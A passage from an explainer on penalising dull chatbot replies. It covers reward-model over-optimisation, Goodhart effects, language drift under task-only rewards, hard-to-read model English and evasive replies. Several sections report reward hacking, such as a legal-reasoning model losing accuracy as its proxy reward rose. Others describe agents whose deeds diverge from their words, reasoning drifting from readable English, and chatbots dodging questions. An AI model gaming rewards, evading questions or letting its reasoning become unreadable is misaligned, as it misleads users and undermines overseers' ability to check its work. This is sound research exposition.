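If the chatbot receives the bonus again every turn, its best policy is to stall. Fixing the number of turns would prevent this, but the bonus would still lack the potential-based form that the theorem requires. In a one-turn conversation, a potential-based bonus equals −Φ(s₀) for every possible reply. A dull-reply penalty must rank some replies above others, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

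A reward change that lacks this form is not necessarily harmful. According to the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any other kind of change may make the best policy worse unless one assumes more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later extended the theorem to the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies. But a dull-reply penalty is meant to change which policy is best. If the starting objective is likelihood and the highest-scoring reply is "I don't know", a bonus guaranteed to preserve the best policy would preserve that reply. Designers who want a different reply to score highest have to give up the guarantee and check the new best policy some other way.

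### The over-optimisation curve

The theorems leave open how much optimisation it takes for a proxy to fail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this for the reward models used in preference training. They used one large reward model in place of human raters, who would have cost too much to consult at every stage, and treated its score as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of replies with this "gold" model and trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised language models against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

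They tracked how far each policy had moved from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This takes the logarithm of how many times more probable a reply has become, and averages it over the new policy's replies. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how fast the gold score climbs at first, and β sets how strongly it then bends down. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n formula gives a gold score that peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and returns to its starting value at d = 5, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about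 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

If normally distributed random error were the only problem, the gold score would never fall. The researchers therefore attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, and warn that the curve may not hold for models capable of adversarial strategies.

An example with three replies shows how the shape can arise. The starting probabilities and quality figures come from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), and the replies are added here for illustration. "My name is Robert" has a quality of 0.9 and a starting probability of 49%, "I don't know" has 0.6 and 49%, and "Marmalade" has 0.4 and 2%. The proxy is 0.6 times the quality, plus a bonus of 0.4 for an unusual word, which only "Marmalade" earns. This gives scores of 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Optimisation multiplies each probability by exp(strength × proxy) and rescales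 the results to add up to 100%.

| Strength | "My name is Robert" | "I don't know" | "Marmalade" | Average proxy | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, the proxy rises mostly because the model gives less probability to "I don't know", which is what the designers wanted. Once that reply has almost gone, the proxy can rise much further only if probability moves from a sensible reply such as "My name is Robert" to an irrelevant one such as "Marmalade".

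*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains geometrically why pursuing a proxy can first help and then harm the real goal. For example, a walker might want to go north but have instructions to get as far east-north-east as possible. In an open field, following the instructions also takes the walker north. But if the walker reaches a fence running from north-west to south-east, the only way to get further east-north-east is to follow it south-east, which loses ground to the north. A chatbot reaches a fence of this kind when the probability of some reply falls to zero and can't be reduced further.

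Whether the true reward falls depends on the angle between the two goals and on the limits on possible behaviour. Karwowski and colleagues tested this in thousands of small simulated environments, such as grids and trees, with proxies that mixed the true reward with a random one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That share depends on how they generated the environments and proxies, so it isn't an estimate for chatbots, but it shows that a flawed proxy can often be optimised heavily without the true reward falling. Hand-written proxies did worse in a much smaller sample. Skalse and colleagues cite a study in which researchers deliberately built flawed proxies for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five.

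### What later work has added

The 2022 experiments varied the amount of preference data but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. The best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons the proxy has learned from and K is the permitted KL divergence. Beyond K ≈ log M, moving further from the starting policy brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. They tested the part about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √log M by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted the results almost as well, so the firmer finding is that returns to data diminish very quickly. A hand-written dull-reply penalty doesn't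 learn from comparisons at all, so collecting more of them does nothing to correct it.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same decline in methods that train a chatbot directly on people's comparisons of replies, sometimes during the first pass through the data. When there is a separate reward model, retraining it on fresh feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

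In a case from October 2026, described in *Better Call Reward* (2026), the true score of a legal-reasoning model fell from the first measurement of reward training onwards. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while correct answers to 84 test questions fell from 42 to 28. After training, accuracy on a larger test had dropped by 43 percentage points, and the answers were 86 words longer, with more citations and more legalese. A bad enough proxy can make a policy much worse even when the policy has barely changed. At step 45, the KL divergence from the starting model was under 0.01, compared with about 6 for picking the best of 1,000 replies.

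Adding a dull-reply penalty edits the reward, and *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) describes a way to predict the effects of such edits. The method scores samples from the current policy with the old and new reward models, then uses the differences to forecast which behaviours will change and by how much. Designers could use it to learn before training that a penalty is likely to, say, make replies longer. It might miss an exploit that the current policy almost never produces, such as "Marmalade" in most chatbots.

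### Bad proxies, failed optimisers and overfitting

Bad replies after reward training can have causes other than a bad reward. The optimiser may have failed to find replies that score well, or the model may have overfitted, meaning it learned its training messages too specifically and does poorly on others. Comparing three measurements usually identifies the cause.

| Fault | Proxy score on training messages | Proxy score on new messages | Human ratings on new messages |
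|---|---|---|---|
| Failed optimiser | Low | Low | Usually low |
| Overfitting | High | Low | Usually low |
| Bad proxy | High | High | Low |

A more direct check is to compute the proxy score of a good human reply to the same message. If it beats the chatbot's reply, the optimiser missed a higher-scoring reply. If the chatbot's worse reply scores higher, the proxy is at fault. By this check, the high ranking of "I don't know" that Khayrallah and Sedoc largely fixed with better settings was a training fault. But a more thorough search wouldn't have prevented "Blue!", because the 2015 system had already found real names and scored them lower.

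Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, similarly separates overfitting from over-optimisation. An overfitted model does worse on new examples of the task it trained on, while an over-optimised model has improved at that task, but it was the wrong one to train on. Gao, Schulman and Hilton regard overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, as does *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), because the score on a finite set of examples is itself a proxy. The two problems need different remedies, since more training messages will reduce overfitting but won't change a formula that scores "Marmalade" above "Robert".

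Learned rewards blur the distinction, because a reward model can overfit the comparisons it learned from, which makes it a bad proxy for the chatbot trained on it. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment that looked for this by splitting the comparisons in half, training a reward model on each half, and training a chatbot against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. The method can detect errors that differ between the halves, but if the raters all liked long replies, both models would reward length and their scores would agree.

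## How rewarding unusual wording produces unnatural language

The 2015 commonness score subtracts λ log p(T), so a reply scores higher when a language model gives it a low probability without the message as input. "I don't know" has a high probability, but so does most good English, and a scrambled sentence has a very low one. Li and colleagues tried the formula and reported that the term "penalizes not only high-frequency, generic responses, but also fluent ones".

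### Why a weight below 1 is no protection

Li and colleagues found that their system tended to select ungrammatical replies because the likelihood term didn't penalise them enough. In theory, this shouldn't happen when λ is below 1. A scrambled sentence is improbable with or without the message. If it is unrelated to the message, p(T | S) equals p(T), and its score is (1 − λ) log p(T), a large negative number, so sensible replies should easily score higher.

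An invented example shows how this can happen. The last three columns give the score at three values of λ.

| Reply to "What is your name?" | Log probability given the message | Log probability without it | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I don't know. | −3 | −5 | −3 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| My name is Robert. | −5 | −10 | −5 | 0 | 4 |
| Robert my is name the. | −15 | −22 | −15 | −4 | 4.8 |

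The sensible reply scores higher than "I don't know" once λ exceeds 0.4, and the scrambled reply scores higher than both once λ exceeds 0.83. Between those values, the sensible reply scores highest, as intended.

By the model's estimates, the question makes the scrambled sentence about 1,100 times more probable than usual, and "My name is Robert" only about 150 times. That may be partly right, since a jumble containing "name" and "Robert" does have some connection with the question. But a log probability of −22 is about 3 in 10 billion, and no collection of dialogue is big enough to check such a figure. If the model had estimated the scrambled sentence's log probability given the message as −20 instead of −15, that sentence couldn't have won at any λ below 1.25. So the formula can fail even if the model's estimates are accurate for everything people normally say. One bad string is enough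 if its two tiny probabilities are inconsistent with each other, and a search that keeps 200 candidates at every step examines a lot of strings.

### Penalising only the first few words

Li and colleagues' remedy was to apply the penalty only to the first few words of a reply. They argued that these words largely determine the rest of the sentence, so penalising them does the most for variety. They also found that the ungrammatical stretches tended to come late, especially in long sentences, where the message has less influence on the next word. Fading the penalty out gradually worked no better than a sharp cut-off.

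In the invented example, suppose the first two words account for −3 of the −5 for "I don't know", −6 of the −10 for "My name is Robert", and −11 of the −22 for the scrambled sentence. If the penalty applies only to those two words and λ is 1, the scores are 0, 1 and −4, and the scrambled sentence would win only if λ were above 2. The cut-off limits how much a reply can gain by being improbable, but it has no effect on very short replies such as "Blue!", which end before reaching it.

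The researchers used distinct-2 and BLEU to compare this version with the one that reorders a list of candidates. BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation, measures how many words and short phrases a reply shares with human replies.

| Data | System | BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film subtitles | Likelihood only | 1.28 | 0.014 |
| Film subtitles | Penalty on the first words | 1.74 | 0.066 |
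| Film subtitles | Reordered list | 1.44 | 0.030 |
| Twitter | Likelihood only | 4.31 | 0.107 |
| Twitter | Penalty on the first words | 4.86 | 0.175 |
| Twitter | Reordered list | 5.22 | 0.270 |

Both versions beat plain likelihood on both measures. Reordering is safer for grammar because its candidates come from the likelihood model and are generally well formed. On film subtitles, though, the candidates were so bland that reordering had few better replies to promote, and penalising the first words worked better.

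None of these figures directly measures whether the change fixed the bad grammar. BLEU measures overlap, not grammar, and human judges rated only the reordering version, which averaged 3.84 out of 5. The paper prints some randomly chosen replies from the version with the penalty on the first words, and these are mostly fluent, but several have little to do with the message. "I'm losing my grip" drew the reply "I'm the only one in the world", and "This has nothing to do with him" drew "I know him as much."

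### Turning up the rarity of words

See and colleagues tested the word-rarity measure much more thoroughly in 2019. Their chatbot had learned from 2.5 million Twitter exchanges, and then from conversations in which two people with invented personas get to know each other. To steer it, they changed the score of each candidate word w while the chatbot was writing:

score(w) = log p(w | the conversation and the reply so far) + weight × rarity(w)

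Rarity runs from 0 to 1, so a weight of 4 multiplies the odds of the rarest word over the most common one by about 55, and a weight of 10 by about 22,000. The table shows how the chatbot responded to someone who said they were studying law.

| Weight | Average rarity of the reply | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.6% | Oh |
| 0 | 17.1% | That sounds like a lot of fun! |
| 3 | 18.3% | The same remark, followed by "How long have you been studying?" |
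| 7 | 38.5% | I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test |
| 10 | 71.9% | Oh wow! Merna jean isa paino yi hao hui bu… |

At a weight of 3, the chatbot asks a sensible follow-up question. At 7, the words still relate to studying but the sentence is incoherent, and at 10 the reply is barely English. See and colleagues found that a weight that produces a sensible reply to one message may produce nonsense in response to another.

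They then had over 100 crowdworkers talk to each of 28 versions of the chatbot. Each crowdworker chatted for six turns and answered eight questions about the conversation, most of them on a scale from 1 to 4. These are the average ratings for the rarity settings, adjusted for how generous each rater was. All the chatbots in the table, including the one with a weight of 0, also had a penalty for repeating themselves.

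| Speaker | Engaging | Interesting | Fluent | Makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight −10 | 2.41 | 2.35 | 3.19 | 3.28 |
| Weight −4 | 2.76 | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| Weight 0 | 2.82 | 2.84 | 3.53 | 3.58 |
| Weight 4 | 2.96 | 2.94 | 3.45 | 3.54 |
| Weight 6 | 2.91 | 2.93 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Weight 8 | 2.39 | 2.49 | 2.54 | 2.87 |
| Human | 3.04 | 2.92 | 3.36 | 3.68 |

Human raters found the chatbot more engaging at a weight of 4, but less fluent and sensible. These changes were small, given that each rating is uncertain by about 0.1. At a weight of 8, fluency was a full point lower than with no steering, and the chatbot was less engaging than before. This rise and fall in engagement is typical of an over-optimised proxy.

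The peak came at a weight of 4, where the average rarity of the chatbot's words was 0.212, the same as in the human conversations. Without steering, the chatbot used words that were too common (0.177), so raising the weight to 4 brought it closer to how people talk, and raising it further moved it away again.

See and colleagues also showed crowdworkers pairs of conversations and asked which speaker was more interesting. The chatbot with a weight of 4 beat the unsteered one 75.5% of the time, and the chatbot with a weight of 6 beat it 84.1% of the time. A designer who used only this test might have chosen a weight of 6 and missed that the ratings for fluency and sense had already begun to fall.

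### Repetition, relatedness and questions

The largest improvement in the study came from penalising repetition. Before the penalty, 47% of the chatbot's word pairs had already appeared in its own earlier turns, compared with 5% for people. Cutting this to under 1% raised engagingness from 2.29 to 2.82, fluency from 3.09 to 3.53 and sense from 3.35 to 3.58. Repetition is one form of dullness, so penalising dullness doesn't always damage the language, at least when the chatbot starts out this repetitive.

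Steering the chatbot towards words related to the other person's last message went worse. When asked about going for coffee, it replied "I do, usually at starbucks." at a moderate weight and "Not often, usually with drinks, espresso, latte, tea, etc." at a high one. None of the settings made the chatbot more engaging. After reading 100 examples, the researchers judged that a weight of 5 made it less likely to ignore people. But crowdworkers rated it a slightly worse listener at that weight, and its rating for making sense fell from 3.70 to 3.41. See and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers tolerate generic, unrelated remarks more readily than slightly nonsensical ones. If that's right, researchers who are tired of dull chatbots may set their penalties higher than ordinary users would like.

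They also varied how often the chatbot asked questions. Raising the scores of question words and the question mark sometimes produced "What???????" or "Who? When? How?", while lowering them discouraged statements that happened to contain a question word, such as "I'm learning how to knit". So for the human ratings, they instead labelled the training conversations by whether each turn contained a question mark and trained the chatbot to ask questions at a requested rate.

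The most engaging version asked a question in 65.7% of its turns, compared with 50.0% for the unsteered chatbot and 28.8% in the human conversations. Raising the rate to 99.5% lowered engagingness from 2.99 to 2.74, but only 11.9% of raters complained of too many questions. Raters judged the best listener to be a version that asked questions in 48.9% of its turns. These figures may not hold elsewhere, since the task told people to get to know each other.

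Making a chatbot engaging is evidently a different goal from making it human-like. The question-asking chatbot scored 2.99 for engagingness, close to the 3.04 for people, but when raters judged whether they had been talking to a human, it scored 2.35 and people scored 3.35.

Penalties can also interfere with each other. The chatbot set to ask a question every turn did so in only 79.7% of turns at first, because the repetition penalty discouraged it from reusing word pairs such as "do you" and "what is". The researchers had to relax that penalty to raise the rate.

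### Changing word scores or training on labelled examples

See and colleagues also used the labelling method to control word rarity. They sorted the training replies into ten groups by the average rarity of their words, and trained the chatbot to write a reply for a given group. When somebody mentioned studying law, the chatbot replied "Sounds like you are a great person!" for the lowest group and "That sounds like a rewarding career!" for the second highest. The range is narrow, and every reply they printed makes sense.

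| | Average rarity | Interesting | Fluent | Makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest labelled group | 0.246 | 2.79 | 3.41 | 3.51 |
| Word scores, weight 6 | 0.255 | 2.93 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Word scores, weight 8 | 0.404 | 2.49 | 2.54 | 2.87 |

At similar levels of rarity, the two methods get similar ratings. But a designer can keep raising a weight, while the labels go no higher than the rarest replies in the data. People wrote all of those replies, so even the group labelled rarest is a sample of normal conversation, which protects against extremal Goodhart.

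This protection also limits the chatbot, which can learn only what the data contains. People seldom repeat themselves enough to provide examples of repetition, so See and colleagues couldn't control it with labels. The chatbot could learn simple features of a reply, such as whether it contained a question mark, but it learned almost nothing from labels for how closely the reply was related to the message, which depends on both turns. The rarity labels also made less difference to raters than weighting did. In the side-by-side test, the labelled chatbot beat the unsteered one only 56.2% of the time, compared with 75.5% for a chatbot with a weight of 4 and almost the same rarity.

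### Rewards that don't depend on wording

During reward training, a model's language can move away from human usage even when nothing in the reward favours odd wording and there is no penalty for dull replies. This is called language drift. If the reward measures only whether a task succeeded, replacing odd words with ordinary ones may not change the score, whereas it would lower the score under a high rarity weight. Nothing then keeps the wording close to normal English.

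In 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues trained agents to negotiate in English, then trained them further on a reward for the negotiation's outcome. The agents' language quickly diverged from English. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured how far such language moves. One model translated French picture captions into English, and a second translated that English into German. The first model's reward was the log probability that the second gave to the correct German caption. The reward did not measure the quality of the English in between, but the researchers had correct English captions to compare it with.

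| Training | BLEU for the English | BLEU for the German |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Second model trained, first left alone | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both trained on the task alone | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Task and fluency rewards | 23.6 | 27.7 |
| Task, fluency and picture rewards | 24.8 | 28.1 |

With the task reward alone, the German improved while the English became incoherent. One message read "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the second model correctly turned it into German for "a child is sitting on a rock". Nothing in the training data linked "punk" with children, so the two models must have developed this shared meaning during reward training. "Punk" replaced "child" in 15 of the 35 test captions that contained "child". Repeated words also made the messages so long that the researchers had to cap their length.

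To counter the drift, Lee and colleagues added a reward for fluency, β log p(T), where p(T) is again the probability from an ordinary language model. This is the 2015 penalty with the sign reversed. It restored much of the English but had the opposite side effect, making the model overuse common words. One message lost the colour of a man's jacket and gained a pair of quotation marks, which are frequent in the text the language model had learned from. The messages contained 2,867 different words before reward training, 3,197 after training without the fluency reward, and 2,438 after training with it.

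Another reward helped preserve the meaning by scoring how well each English message matched the picture that the caption described. The score came from a separate model trained to pair pictures with captions. With all three rewards, "punk" no longer stood for "child", and both translations improved.

Improvement did not require drift in this experiment. Training only the second model produced most of the improvement in German without changing the English, and the versions with extra rewards did better than the one that had drifted most.

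Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) list three forms of language drift in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*. Sentences can lose their grammar, as when "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?" Words can change their meaning, as "punk" has. An agent can also keep using normal language while its actions no longer match its words, as when it agrees to one deal and carries out another. Readers would notice missing grammar at once, but an agent with this third problem could still pass any test of fluency.

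Lu and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no extra reward. A copy of the model trains on the task for a while and then writes examples. The original model trains to imitate these examples for a limited number of steps, and the next copy starts from the updated original. Because the imitation is brief, the original tends to pick up consistent patterns but not one-off quirks. They report that this reduced drift and improved task scores, both in a toy game of describing objects and in the French–German translation task.

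### What the 2026 theorems prove

Many current models learn to solve mathematics and programming problems through reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then an answer. In the simplest version, a program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it isn't, whatever the reasoning looks like. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied how a model's language can change under such a reward. They deliberately left out cases where odd text scores well because of a flaw in the reward, so their results aren't evidence about the effects of penalising dull replies.

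They define the drift of a policy π as

LD(π) = average over problems x of KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) )

P is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write. The drift is again a KL divergence, but averaged over the texts people would write instead of the model's own. If the model gives zero probability to something a person might write, the drift is infinite.

Their first theorem is that training on correctness alone permits unlimited drift. The proof starts from any model and mixes in a policy that always writes the least human-like reasoning available, followed by the right answer. As that policy's share grows, the reward never falls below its starting value, while the probability of normal reasoning shrinks towards zero.

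The second theorem is that training a model to imitate recorded reasoning puts a finite limit on drift. Each step has to fit the recorded texts at least as well as the step before, so the model can't drift arbitrarily far from them. The limit depends on how human-like those texts are.

The third theorem has the most worrying interpretation. Sullivan and Koller prove that loosening any limit on drift would allow a higher reward. They conclude that nobody can keep the reasoning of the most advanced models readable without giving up some performance.

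The proof supports that conclusion less strongly than it seems to, because part of what the theorem counts as drift is being right more often. An ideal policy gives wrong answers zero probability. People sometimes give wrong answers, so by this definition the ideal policy has drifted infinitely far from them, even if it reasons in plain English. If people get a problem right 90% of the time, and a model that reasons just like them gets it right 99.9% of the time, the model's drift is 0.37. At 99.9999% the drift is 1.06, and it keeps growing as the errors vanish.

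Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that all of the drift could come from the answers. They reply that human-like reasoning leads to wrong answers on a problem people can't solve, so a model that followed such reasoning with the right answer would have changed what the reasoning meant. This is a fair point about reasoning copied from people who fail, but a model could also find a correct argument that no person had thought of and write it in clear English.

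The theorem also doesn't show how much a limit on drift would reduce the reward, and the paper has no experiment that measures this. In other work, the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that mixed English and Chinese, found that penalising the mixture made its reasoning easier to read but lowered its performance. But in the 2019 translation experiment, rewards that kept the English normal also improved the task score. Neither result contradicts the theorem, which concerns the best reward any policy could earn. Real training falls well short of that maximum, and a constraint may help it find a better policy.

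The paper compared imitation with correctness rewards, using three small models and a set of school mathematics problems. To measure drift, Sullivan and Koller cut each piece of reasoning off at every tenth of its length and had three other models guess the final answer without seeing the problem. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning learned from correctness rewards was harder to follow than reasoning learned by imitation, but for Qwen there was almost no difference.

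The researchers attribute this to how new the task was to each model. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop once it had answered. Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve them. The explanation fits, but it is based on only three models and one set of problems. Llama and Gemma also ended up much less accurate, at 23% and 12% against Qwen's 79%, though the gap in drift persisted when the researchers compared versions of similar accuracy. The drift was mild. In a problem about a $100 grooming bill, one model wrote that the dog cost $100 and still got the right answer.

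### Hard-to-read English in current models

Readers also complain about the English of recent models. The University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* explains "Claudish", a nickname for the style of Claude Code and other coding agents. These agents pack complicated relationships into very short statements, using expressions such as "gated on" and "load-bearing". Sullivan and Koller give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", with the translation "Only owners can merge."

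Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, counted features that earlier experiments had linked to slower or harder reading. They collected chats, coding sessions and essays from nine leading or nearly leading models, including four versions of Claude and three of GPT-5.6. They also collected essays and some chats from five smaller models. The features included word pairs that never occur in a large sample of human text, nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), three or more nouns in a row ("horror movie soundtrack generator"), and lifeless things doing what only living things normally do ("The whole conversation is eating its own tail").

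All nine models used rare word sequences more often than people did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs meant for living things. Most also strung more nouns together and put words that belong together further apart. However, the comparisons with people are rough because they use film subtitles in place of chat and a question-and-answer site in place of coding sessions.

For a closer comparison, Clark and colleagues machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but changes the wording. Most of the features became less common, so the models could have said much the same thing more simply. Machine translation tends to make any writer's style plainer, which would exaggerate the effect, but text from the small Llama models changed much less.

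The researchers didn't test whether readers found text with these features harder to understand. Some of the features they counted are everyday English, such as leaving out "that" in "the job you hate".

They suspect the cause is training on correct answers under pressure to be brief. To test whether this could be the cause, they trained a small model to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences, rewarding correctness and penalising length. Most descriptions had two correct wordings, one slightly longer than the other because of, for example, an optional "that".

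With no length penalty and no KL penalty (a penalty for moving away from the starting model's probabilities), runs ended up using the short version anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time. Both versions earned the same reward, so the outcome was arbitrary. With any length penalty, every run ended up using the short version almost every time, whereas people choose between the two depending on context. The habit spread to other phrases with an optional "that", but to only one of four unrelated constructions. Adding a KL penalty made the shift more gradual.

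This shows that penalising length can unintentionally change grammar, but not that it did so in Claude or GPT-5.6, whose training the researchers couldn't observe. Olmo, a family of open models available at several stages of training, provides some indirect support. The unusual features were more common in the model trained to follow instructions than in the base model, and more common still in the one trained to reason. Clark and colleagues think preference training is a less likely source of the compression, because it tends to reward longer replies.

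The style can also improve between versions. Claude Opus 5.5 had fewer of the difficult features than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of them the difference was clearly larger than the margin of error.

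## How models avoid dull phrases and still evade the question

A chatbot can write ordinary English, avoid every stock phrase and still not answer the question. In 2016, Li and colleagues tested their chatbots with messages that included "What's your full name?" An earlier model replied "I have no idea." The model they had trained to write replies that are easy to answer said "What's yours?" The second reply keeps the conversation going, but it doesn't give a name either.

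### Dull replies, evasions and honest ignorance

Linguists often describe such failures using the maxims for cooperative speakers from the philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Under the maxim of Quantity, a speaker gives as much information as the conversation requires, and no more. Under Quality, the speaker tries to say only what is true and backed by evidence. Relation requires relevance, and Manner requires clarity. Khayrallah and Sedoc illustrate violations of all four with replies to "What color is grass?" The answer "I don't know" breaks Quantity, "Grass is purple" breaks Quality, "I like pizza" breaks Relation, and "is green grass usually" breaks Manner.

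An evasive reply is fluent but avoids giving the content the message asked for. Like a generic reply, it breaks the maxim of Quantity, but it can be very specific. *I Never Said That* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of answering "Have you seen my chocolates?" with "You should not keep your chocolates all around the house." A penalty on common replies wouldn't apply to it, because it would make no sense after most other messages. It sounds relevant because it mentions the chocolates, but the person who asked still doesn't know where they are.

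"I don't know" is harder to classify because the classification depends on what the speaker knows. Khayrallah and Sedoc count it as a breach of Quantity when a system "could have given a better or more informative answer". If it couldn't, the reply is an abstention, a refusal to answer for lack of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* notes that the maxims often conflict, and that a speaker without enough evidence may have to choose between saying too little and saying something unfounded. A speaker who abstains accepts the first, a breach of Quantity, to avoid the second, a breach of Quality.

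An abstention also makes it clear that no answer was given. According to *Evasion In Question-Answer Argumentation* (1998), evasion differs from opting out because listeners can't easily tell that they haven't had an answer. That makes evasion hard to measure. Thomas and colleagues had people label 3,445 questions and answers from interviews with US presidents. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between annotators was 0.97 for telling clear answers from open refusals, but 0.65 for telling clear answers from ambivalent ones, a category that includes deflection.

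Programs also struggle to recognise evasion. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes a classifier for such interviews that failed to recognise "Whose role?" as a non-reply to a question about somebody's role in Syria. The researchers call it "a pure deflection" and suspect that very short replies give the classifier too little to go on, which may also apply to "What's yours?" because it is about as short.

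Khayrallah and Sedoc's own measure can't detect it either, because the measure checks only whether a model prefers "I don't know" to the recorded reply. Their human ratings show what such a check can miss. They tried a method from Csaky and colleagues that filters the most open-ended messages and replies out of the training data. With well-tuned settings, filtering raised the rating for interest from 2.7 to 3.3 out of 5, but it lowered fluency from 4.8 to 4.4 and made replies less relevant to the message, with coherence falling from 3.8 to 3.1.

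### Two simulated agents

Li and colleagues trained their 2016 chatbot in three stages. They first used likelihood training on about 80 million examples from film subtitles, with the two previous turns as input and the next turn as output. They then used policy gradient to reward replies from which a program could guess the message, as in one version of their 2015 score. They added this second stage because a model that started out dull would have produced too little variety to learn from. They called the result the mutual-information model, a name they also used for the version that reorders a list of candidate replies by the same score.

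In the last stage, two simulated agents talked to each other. One replied to a subtitle line, the other replied to that reply, and so on, for two turns at first and up to five later. A program sampled five candidate replies at each turn. Policy gradient then made replies more probable if the conversations they appeared in had earned a high total reward for ease of answering, new information and coherence.

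The researchers tested the models on 1,000 opening messages.

| Model | Average turns | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 2.68 | 0.0062 | 0.015 |
| Mutual information | 3.40 | 0.011 | 0.031 |
| Full reward | 4.48 | 0.017 | 0.041 |

A conversation counted as over when an agent used one of eight dull phrases, or when two consecutive turns from the same agent shared more than 80% of their words. The researchers also kept every conversation under eight turns.

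Those stopping rules look a lot like the reward, which also used a list of eight dull phrases and a penalty for repetition. The paper doesn't state whether the two lists are the same. Either way, the turn count partly measures what the training rewarded. A model that replaced every "I don't know" with an equally empty phrase missing from the list would have longer conversations by this count.

The human judgments don't depend on any list of dull phrases. Three crowdworkers judged each pair of outputs, one from the model with the full reward and one from the mutual-information model.

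| What the judges compared | Full reward won | Lost | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which single reply is better | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Which single reply is easier to respond to | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Which five-turn conversation is better | 72% | 12% | 16% |

Excluding ties, people preferred the new model in 53% of comparisons on the quality of single replies, 69% on how easy its replies were to answer, and 86% on whole conversations. The model therefore did better on ease of answering, which the reward was meant to measure, but barely better on the quality of single replies. Li and colleagues expected this because they had trained the model for long-term reward rather than for the best next reply.

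The 72% is the best evidence in the paper that penalising dull replies helps, but the baseline was weak. Its conversations lasted 3.4 turns on average before a dull phrase or a repetition, and the judges read five turns, so many of them had probably broken down before the end. A conversation can contain dodged questions and still easily beat one that repeats "See you later" for four turns.

### What the chatbot said instead

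The paper prints nine randomly sampled messages with replies from both models. These are five of them.

| Message | Full reward | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| What's your full name? | What's yours? | I have no idea. |
| Do you have any feelings for me? | I don't want to hurt your feelings. | I don't know what you are talking about. |
| How much time do you have here? | Ten seconds. | Not long enough. Sorry, sir. |
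| How old are you? | I'm 16, why are you asking? | I'm 16. |
| We'd have to talk to him. | About what? | I mean, he's a good guy |

The mutual-information model used a stock phrase in two of the nine examples, the questions about a name and about feelings. The newer model avoided the phrase both times but still gave no direct answer. Most people who had asked would infer an answer from "I don't want to hurt your feelings", but "What's yours?" doesn't imply one.

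In other cases, the newer model's reply was more informative than the older model's, as with "Ten seconds." Seven of the nine messages are questions, and the newer model answered five of them directly. The older model also answered five, if "Not long enough" counts as an answer. In this tiny sample, the reward changed what the chatbot said when it dodged a question but didn't make it dodge more often.

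It isn't clear which part of the reward favoured "What's yours?", but coherence is a likelier cause than ease of answering. Half of the coherence term rewards a reply if a program can guess the previous message from it, and "What's yours?" nearly always follows a question containing "your". The ease-of-answering term is computed by a likelihood-trained model that tends to answer questions about names with "I don't know", so by its estimates, asking for a name could easily draw a dull reply. Khayrallah and Sedoc argue that the kind of score used for coherence measures relevance rather than variety. If so, it measures only part of relevance, because a returned question can fit the message as closely as an answer does.

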